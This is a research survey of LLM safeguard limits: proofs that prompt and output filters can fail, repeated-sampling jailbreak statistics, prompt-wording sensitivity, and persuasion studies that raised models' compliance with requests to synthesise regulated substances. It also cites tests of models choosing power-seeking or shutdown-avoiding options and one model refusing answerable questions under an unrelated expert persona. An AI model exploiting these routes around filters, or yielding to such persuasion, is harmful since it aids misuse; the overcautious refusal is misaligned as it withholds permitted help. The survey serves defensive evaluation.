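In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter exists. They use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a long computation to open. They construct a model that opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. The filter then doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it cannot tell a prompt that contains one from an innocent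 prompt. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may seem contrived. They compare it to a flaw in smart contracts, the programs that run on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that had seemed like a theoretical edge case until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. Still, their theorem shows only that some model defeats every fast filter, not that every model does. They defend the restriction to fast filters by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would be an alternative to the model, and that somebody would then have to align the filter. The proof doesn't cover developers willing to run a slow, capable filter. For everyone else, it identifies a real weakness, which is that a filter cannot judge content that the model can work out but the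 filter can't.

An output filter has more information because it receives both the prompt and the response. Ball and colleagues show that it can still fail when harm is difficult to recognise, even if it runs for longer than the model. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. They again prove that filtering fails for some models and some standards of harm, but they don't estimate how common such cases are.

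In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study when a perfect output filter exists if computing time is unlimited. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, if a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the correct answer about whether an output is forbidden.

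A simple text search can enforce a ban on the word "goblin", but a ban on programs that would delete the user's files is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can always tell whether a program breaks it. A program that leaves the files alone until a final command deletes them breaks the ban only if it reaches that command. A perfect filter would therefore have to determine whether the rest of the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable rule, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prompts and concludes that no robust set of rules can screen out all undesirable prompts.

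These results are less discouraging than they sound. Real products limit the length of a response, so the number of possible outputs is finite, and a list could in principle record the correct verdict on each. The list might be far too long to build, but the proof no longer rules out a perfect filter. The error rate can also be tiny despite infinitely many errors, if the texts that cause them almost never come up.

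Attackers look for the texts that a filter gets wrong, so a low average error rate can be misleading. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use: the share of uses that are attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage a successful attack does. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each successful one does $1 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

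For AI agents that run programs, Amer and colleagues suggest controlling actions instead of predicting them from text. For example, a monitor can stop a program when it tries to delete a file. The monitor can be perfect if someone has listed the harmful actions and it can observe and block every action the program takes. It is less helpful when the harm lies in the text itself, such as an answer that a person reads.

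To look for errors in particular filters, Kezins (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, mapped where known toxic prompts fell in each classifier's internal space, and enclosed those points in boxes. A program checked whether each classifier would pass any point inside a box as harmless. It found such points in every configuration, although all three classifiers had scored well in ordinary tests. These errors may be harder to exploit than to prove, because a point in that space need not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

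### Whether a user can get a particular output

Unlike filter designers, most people who write prompts want a certain output and need to know whether any prompt will produce it. Engineers use control theory to frame similar questions about aircraft and power grids. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply it to conversations with language models and image generators.

An output is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of permitted inputs leads to it within a set number of turns. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every opening. Suppose a conversation can open with "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey". If some request gets a reply of exactly five words after "Hi" and "Hello", but no request does after "Hey", a five-word reply is reachable from two openings, but the model isn't controllable to that length. This standard is strict,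 so Cheng and colleagues use a relaxed version that counts an output if the model can reach it from a large share of openings, set at 90% in their experiments.

They also measure calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request. A shower that can produce any temperature is controllable, but if the markings on its dial are wrong, it is poorly calibrated.

Nobody can test every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable outputs by sampling. They divide the possible results into N bins, draw inputs at random and record which bins the outputs land in. If an output lands in some bin with probability at least p, then m independent samples all miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing one or more such bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the number of samples must be at least N and satisfy

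m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With p and δ both set to 0.05, the formula requires 104 samples for 10 bins and only 149 for 100 bins. It doesn't depend on how the model works, so researchers can also apply it to commercial models they can't inspect. But it doesn't guarantee anything about results that come up less than 5% of the time, and it holds only for the kinds of input the researchers sampled.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for a story with a given level of formality, from 0% to 100%. A separate model scored each story. If the score was wrong, the next message gave the requested and actual levels and asked for another attempt, for up to five turns. The conversations opened with text unrelated to formality. A result within ten percentage points of a level counted as reaching it.

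Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal writing. With five example stories at different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Of the two that did, Qwen3-4B followed requests more closely, with a median error of nine percentage points.

Feedback often made the models overshoot, but sometimes it had almost no effect. When the target formality was 96.31%, Qwen3-4B's second attempt was "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." After feedback that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", then back to "at once". All of these versions scored above 99%, which was within the experiment's tolerance, but the model made no progress towards the target.

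Among Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), larger models could reach a wider range of formality, but calibration improved mostly between the smaller sizes. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with about 33 if the requested and actual levels were both random.

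A model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on another. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number, but when asked for sentences with a certain average word length, it covered only 7% of the range. On the harder requests it tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range but was not fully controllable on odd and even numbers. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it wasn't fully controllable either, because its success depended on how the conversation had opened, which an average accuracy would not have shown.

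All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's commercial models would perform. The experiments are stronger evidence for the more general point that a developer can't infer control over one property of the output from control over another.

### Why both results can be true

Wolf and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that some prompt can bring out almost any persistent bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues find that ordinary requests often fail to produce even harmless outputs, such as an informal story. The two results are compatible because the best prompt for a purpose can succeed where typical prompts fail.

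Suppose one phrasing in a thousand gets a model to write at 10% formality. A random sample of 104 phrasings would miss it about 90% of the time, and GenCtrl would treat it as negligible anyway because its threshold is 5%. But someone who knew the phrasing could use it whenever they liked. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could reach the levels they requested, so when a model failed, the failure came from the request rather than from an unreachable level.

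An attacker who wants a chatbot to be rude also has a wider target than a user who asks for 26% formality, because many different insults would satisfy the attacker, while the user wants a result in a narrow range. Knowing that prompts can change a model's behavior a lot in one direction doesn't help much with producing a chosen amount of change.

In GenCtrl, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B's controllable range covered barely half of the formality scale after five turns without examples, but the whole scale once they added five examples. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write that without examples, no permitted sequence of inputs could push the model into most of the rest of the scale. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the sampling guarantee covers only the inputs that Cheng and colleagues drew.

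Amo Alonso and Pavone's argument about openings is stronger. A deployed system should reach its target however a conversation begins, but under the strict definition a single adversarial opening can leave nothing controllable, so they too relax the requirement to a large share of openings. The theorem on protective prefixes shows how such an opening could arise. If its assumptions hold, then for protective text of any fixed length, some longer text outweighs it. An operator who has tested an instruction on 90% of typical openings has learned something useful about ordinary customers, but an attacker can choose an opening outside that group.

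## Experiments on repetition: the same prompt asked many times

An attacker who has no better prompt can send the same one again. If its per-attempt success probability is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

because the attacker comes away with nothing only if every attempt fails. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, although the prompt itself is no better than before.

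An attack success rate covers many requests, and their average p doesn't determine how fast the rate grows with repeated attempts. The three imaginary sets of requests below all have the same success rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request: 1% chance | One request in ten: 10% chance; others: none | One request in 100: certain; others: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
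| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

A test that draws one response per request can't distinguish a set in which one request always succeeds from a set in which every request succeeds 1% of the time. The difference matters because a developer could find and fix the request that always succeeds, but has no particular request to fix in the second set.

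### Asking Llama 2 a hundred times

Sampling only one response per request can miss many successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, leaving the temperature at the software's default. None of their three judges recorded a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses the success rate ranged from 50% with the Qwen3 judge to 100% with keyword matching. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and an informal manual check put the success rate after 100 attempts at about 42%.

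If all 50 requests had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of only 0.7% would be enough to succeed on half of them within 100 attempts. A test with one response per request would then record no successes about 71% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses unlikely but not impossible. They leave open how many of the extra successes are incoherent responses that a judge wrongly accepted, though the hand count suggests that many are real.

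Chouldechova and colleagues found that success probabilities were more widely spread at higher temperatures, which matters more for repeated attempts than for single ones. When they drew 49 responses per request at each of many settings, the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, even where the average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20%. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the probability from almost nothing to slightly more. Over 49 attempts, a request that goes from 0% to 2% gains a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that drops from 60% to 40% is still almost certain to do so.

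### How often a refusal changes

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose label varied fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

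Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Most of the unstable requests were ones where the harm is debatable. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time overall, with 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. One response is therefore a fair guide to what the model usually does, but a much weaker guide to what it might do for someone who keeps asking. Even 100 refusals in a row do not rule out a success probability of nearly 3%, since a prompt with that probability would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

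Some labels changed even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, for 5% to 12% of requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes such changes to the way hardware processes prompts in batches. The make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Occasionally the rounding changes which token ranks highest, and the rest of the response then differs. In that study, only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

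The judge also adds some variation. With Qwen 2.5 7B under greedy decoding, the label changed for 81 requests. Larsen found that for nine of these, all five responses were identical and the judge had labelled the same text differently.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested about 225 risky prompts on GPT-4o and three smaller open models. With three responses per prompt at a temperature of zero, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a few prompts caused most of the failures. With up to 100 responses per prompt, some prompts that had looked safe occasionally failed, and models with similar scores on the three-response test differed by as much as a factor of two.

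Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate how often models fail. But if responses are independent, the expected failure rate is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. Short tests do miss many of the prompts that cause only occasional failures, and they measure each model's failure rate less precisely.

All the models in these two studies are small or date from 2024, and Larsen warns that larger or commercial models may behave differently. The studies show that whether a model refuses can depend on chance, but their percentages may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

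### Why success often follows a power law

When researchers plot success against the number of attempts, the same curve keeps appearing, both for jailbreaks and for mathematics problems. If S(k) is the average success rate after k attempts per request, then

−ln S(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the task. This is a power law. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that haven't. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half.

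Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this decline is much slower than the basic formula predicts for any one request. Under that formula, a request with a 50% chance of surviving 100 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of surviving 1,000. They checked existing data on 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems, and found that each one followed the fast, exponential curve and that the slow curve appeared only when the results were averaged.

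The share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls slowly with repeated attempts because some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. Suppose that half of them have a 10% chance of success on each attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on. About 65% of the requests have not succeeded after ten attempts each, 33% after 100, and 16% after 1,000. The easy requests succeed early, so the remaining failures increasingly come from requests with tiny probabilities, and roughly one more group succeeds with each tenfold increase in attempts.

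Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

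The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of requests. Adding a few very hard requests to a benchmark can change the shape of the curve even if the model stays the same.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

One way to forecast success after 1,000 attempts is to estimate each request's p from 100 attempts and put it into the formula. The forecast is then zero for any request with no successes in the first 100, even though such a request might still succeed later.

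Another common way to predict success over many attempts is to plot the early results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this works badly with little data. All the points come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated, and the power law that the line represents may hold only for far more attempts than the test includes. They instead fit a beta distribution to the success probabilities across requests, which allows for requests that are very hard but not impossible. They also make more of their test attempts on the requests that have succeeded least, because those determine the result after many attempts.

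Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same distribution to derive a short formula. If ASRₙ is the success rate after n attempts per request, then for a larger number N,

ASR_N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASRₙ) · (n/N)ᵅ

where α comes from the fitted distribution and plays the same part as b. With α = 0.3, a rate of 60% after 100 attempts becomes about 80% after 1,000. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the actual rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method.

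Feng and colleagues also found that when two attacks are each tried once, the more successful one can fall behind with more attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

These forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that each request's chance of success stays the same. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker uses the last refusal to write the next prompt. The forecasts could be much too low for such an attacker.

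### From a small test to a whole deployment

Once a model is released, the public will send it many more prompts than its developer could test, and most of them will be different. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to estimate how likely the most dangerous prompts in a large deployment are to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure the probability of that behaviour for each test prompt, even when it is far too low to show up in ordinary testing, and then examine how the highest probability grows with the size of the sample.

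Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Testing ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of one in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one in ten. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

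They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these tests, the target was one particular harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities. This leaves out the many other ways a model could give harmful help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful help. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

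The method also works for the instructions that operators write. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 harmless-looking system prompts for uses such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved behavior such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability, across system prompts, that the model would choose such an option were off by an average of five percentage points. They note that the model may behave differently in open-ended work.

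A deployment can be risky even without a single bad prompt. If prompt i has probability pᵢ and each is sent once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, asking each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Testing the prompts one by one for frequent failures would find none.

Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and simulated deployment from the same source, and the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A real product gets billions of prompts from people who change their behaviour as they learn what works, so the forecasts are most useful when a developer keeps updating them with recent traffic.

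### What an attempt costs

The formulas assume that attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is nearly true for someone running an open model on their own computer. On a commercial service, each suspicious request may carry a penalty. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that suspends and then bans accounts for repeated suspicious requests, and checks identities to make new accounts hard to open. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker loses the account after five attempts. Each account then gives the attacker just under a 5% chance of success, so the attacker will need about 20 accounts on average.

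In a proposed test of jailbreak safeguards, a hypothetical developer tells hired attackers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty instead of banning them. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then compares the total effort with estimates of how much time would-be criminals are willing to spend. The developer also retrains its safeguards every day on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a prompt may become less likely to work while the attacker is still trying.

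According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many of the banned users were repeating jailbreaks or how many came back with another account.

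Repeated sampling measures how likely a model still is to answer a harmful request after safety training. To estimate harm, a developer also needs to know how many people would make the request, how long they would persist and whether the answer would help them. Someone who gets one correct answer among 100 responses still has to recognise it, whereas in an experiment the judge identifies it.

Bans don't help an operator whose instructions sometimes fail, because the attempts come from ordinary customers who haven't broken any rule.

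## Experiments on wording: paraphrase, format and persuasion

An operator's customers may phrase the same request differently. One might ask a shop's chatbot when the shop closes, while another asks how late it stays open. The operator wants both to get the right answer. To measure how much such differences matter, researchers keep the task fixed, change only the wording or layout of the prompt, and compare the scores.

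### Measuring prompt sensitivity

In an invented example, a model answers five geography questions three times, with a different instruction each time. A 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | "Please answer the question" | "Answer the question" | "What is the answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest river in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital of Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deepest lake in the world | 1 | 0 | 0 |
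| Largest hot desert | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest mountain in Africa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The simplest measure is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest, which is 40 points here. Many papers also report the standard deviation, which is about 16 points here.

Some researchers instead find the best and worst wording for each question separately. With the worst wordings, the model gets only the river question right (20%), and with the best it gets every question right (100%). This gap of 80 points is twice the spread. A user could reach 80% by always writing "Please answer the question", but reaching 100% would require knowing in advance which instruction suits which question.

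Wording can also change which model looks better. A second model that scored 60% with every instruction would lose to this one under the first instruction and beat it under the third. To measure such changes among K models, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

where dₖ is the change in model k's rank between two wordings. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. If the top two of four models swap places, ρ is 0.8.

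### From punctuation to paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues studied formatting changes that shouldn't matter. Their program, FormatSpread, varies the capitals, spacing, punctuation and numbering in a prompt. It might change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:", or label the options [A] and [B] instead of (A) and (B). They tested five open models and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks in which a model classifies a text or picks an answer from a list.

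Later papers often repeat the largest spread, 76 points for Llama 2 13B, but the median was 7.5 points. That median came from only ten random layouts per task, so the full range is probably wider. To cover more layouts with limited computation, FormatSpread spends half its evaluation budget searching for the best layout and half searching for the worst, testing the most promising candidates most often. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

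Even modest differences in score between prompt layouts can change which model ranks higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who had tried only one layout would have had no sign that the ranking could reverse.

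*State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi and colleagues, tested paraphrases of instructions rather than changes in layout. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Of the 39 tasks, 29 came from two collections that provide only one instruction per task, so scores on them normally depend on one person's wording. The study covered 20 models and more than 6.5 million test instances, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this research.

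Both studies varied an instruction that applied to a whole task. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reworded entire requests, because people using a chatbot rarely separate the instruction from the rest of their request. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A version of GPT-4 then compared each model's response with one it had written itself, so a score of 50% means that it judged the two equally good.

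Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29% on average, 55% with the best wording of each request and 9% with the worst, a gap of 45 points. Like the 80 points in the geography example, this gap comes from choosing the best and worst wordings separately for each request, so it isn't comparable with the spreads in FormatSpread. If the responses were sampled randomly, some of the gap would remain even with identical prompts, because the best of eleven responses usually scores higher than the worst.

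Cao and colleagues looked for a rule that would identify bad wordings in advance and didn't find one. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the overlap was almost zero. A prompt's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its text is to the model, also didn't predict how well the prompt would work.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

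A model that answers "The correct option is the Loire" may get no credit from a scoring program that checks for the letter B. If some prompt wordings produce more of these answers than others, the score will change even though the model is right every time. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way.

One study tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve wordings of each prompt, and scored most of the results in two ways. The first method used fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The second used a language model to judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With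 the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The wordings also ranked the four open models more consistently under the second method, with the average rank correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Carefully written rules can also work well. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the ranking of the models was as stable as with the language-model judge.

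The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models only to 0.50. The paper's main figure for this test is 0.90, but that figure also covers three commercial models. Adding stronger models can raise the correlation without making the order of the weaker ones more stable.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, all twelve wordings led to the same verdict. They take this as evidence that wording has little effect, but at least one wording changed the verdict on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond. The two readings are compatible, because if each wording independently had about a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, 27% of questions would show disagreement while average accuracy would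 hardly change. Someone asking a single question could still get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

Test prompts often include a few solved examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The researchers could put any of the open models they compared in first place by choosing the character.

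The same scoring problem probably explains some of this. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge when Su and colleagues tested it with the standard software behind a public leaderboard, and 83% when Hua and colleagues used a language-model judge. The prompts also differed, but a gap that large suggests that the software either missed many correct answers or presented the questions in a way that made them harder. The spreads were also much smaller on ARC-Challenge, at 2 to 10 points, than on MMLU.

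Scoring is less likely to explain the results of another experiment by Su and colleagues, in which a model had to look up a word in a list of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator between pairs. They found that the model gave the relevant entry 25% more weight when the separator was a line break than when it was a space, so the separator affected how the model processed the list. On a set of common-sense questions, telling Llama 3.1 70B which separator to expect raised its average accuracy from 52% to 78%.

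The evidence from medicine is weaker than its presentation suggests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that slight rephrasing can alter clinical advice, but changing the sentence structure of 100 exam questions reduced the share of valid responses from five older models only from about 99% to between 93% and 95%. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to a patient's body) with "stethoscope".

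### Why one wording suits some questions and not others

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct next token after two prompts with the same meaning, and let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal activations for those prompts. If the activations are close together, then approximately

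|ln p₁ − ln p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where g is the gradient, which measures how quickly ln p changes as the activations change. The right-hand side is therefore the model's sensitivity to a small internal change, multiplied by the distance between the two prompts inside the model. If the gradient had length 0.01 and the distance were 70, the limit would be 0.7, and one prompt could make the correct token about twice as likely as the other.

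In Llama 3.2 3B, the representations of prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to bring the limit close to zero. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu used for comparison, the representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network.

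A high limit allows a large difference in the output but doesn't show that there is one. The formula is also an approximation that assumes the activations are close together, and they grow further apart in the later layers. Liu and Chu have some direct evidence too: when they forced the two sets of activations to match at one layer, the outputs became more alike. But almost any network would be expected to show this effect, and none of their models had more than 4 billion parameters.

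Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation in the results for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. On two of the language tasks, the share was above 70%. The desert question in the table shows such an interaction, because the model gets it right only with "Answer the question", which isn't the best instruction overall. An operator therefore can't assume that the wording with the highest average score is the best one for the next customer's request.

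Sadrieh also tried to remove the problem by training. A common approach is to train a model on several wordings of each instruction at once, averaging the small parameter changes computed from each wording. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings gave changes in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the changes' size. Sadrieh's methods resolve these conflicts before combining the changes, for example by keeping only those that agree with the majority.

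This nearly halved the variation per example in models whose parameters were all trained, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings alone raised accuracy further but did not reliably make the results more consistent. The thesis covers four models from two families, and about half of the variation remains even where the method works best.

### Politeness and expert roles

Popular advice on prompting assumes that some phrasings help in general. A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has tested several of these phrasings in a series called Prompting Science Reports. The first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the GPQA Diamond questions, collecting 100 responses to each question in each wording. One wording began with "Please" and another with "I order you".

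Saying "Please" instead of giving an order changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points. Some questions went better with "Please" and others with the order, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set. The researchers picked out the most extreme questions, which exaggerates the typical effect. But chance can't easily explain a difference of 60 points, because with 100 independent responses per wording, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points. An instruction about how to format the answer was more useful than either tone, since accuracy fell when the researchers left it out.

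*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking a model to reason step by step is becoming less valuable.

Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving the model a role, or persona, such as that of an expert tax analyst. The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested expert roles on six models, along with three roles that implied ignorance (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). It used GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, with 25 responses per question.

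No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other question set, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by about 9 points with the engineering expert role. Roles that implied little knowledge often reduced accuracy, though the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points. With so many combinations of role, model and test, a few odd results are likely by chance.

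A role can also do harm when the model takes it too literally. When assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Meincke, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

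These tests cover factual accuracy, but a persona may still be useful for tone or approach. Search Engine Journal describes separate research in which personas improved tone and safety but made answers less accurate. Both effects were largest in the models best trained to follow instructions.

### Persuasion and objectionable requests

The Wharton group has also studied whether wording can get a model to do something it would normally refuse. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested seven principles of human persuasion in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The principles came from earlier work by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. According to GeekWire, the group asked the model for either an insult or instructions to synthesise a chemical. The model complied 33% of the time without a persuasion principle and 72% with one.

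In a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, for a total of 126,000.

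Overall compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with persuasion. The rates for each principle were as follows.

| Principle | Idea | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | People act consistently with earlier choices | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | People help those they like | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% |
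| Scarcity | People value what may soon be gone | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | People follow what others do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | People favour their own group | 23% | 45% |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. This is good evidence that these particular prompts worked better than their controls, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because each principle had only one pair of prompts, and 18,000 conversations with the same pair can't show how another pair would do. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the principles.

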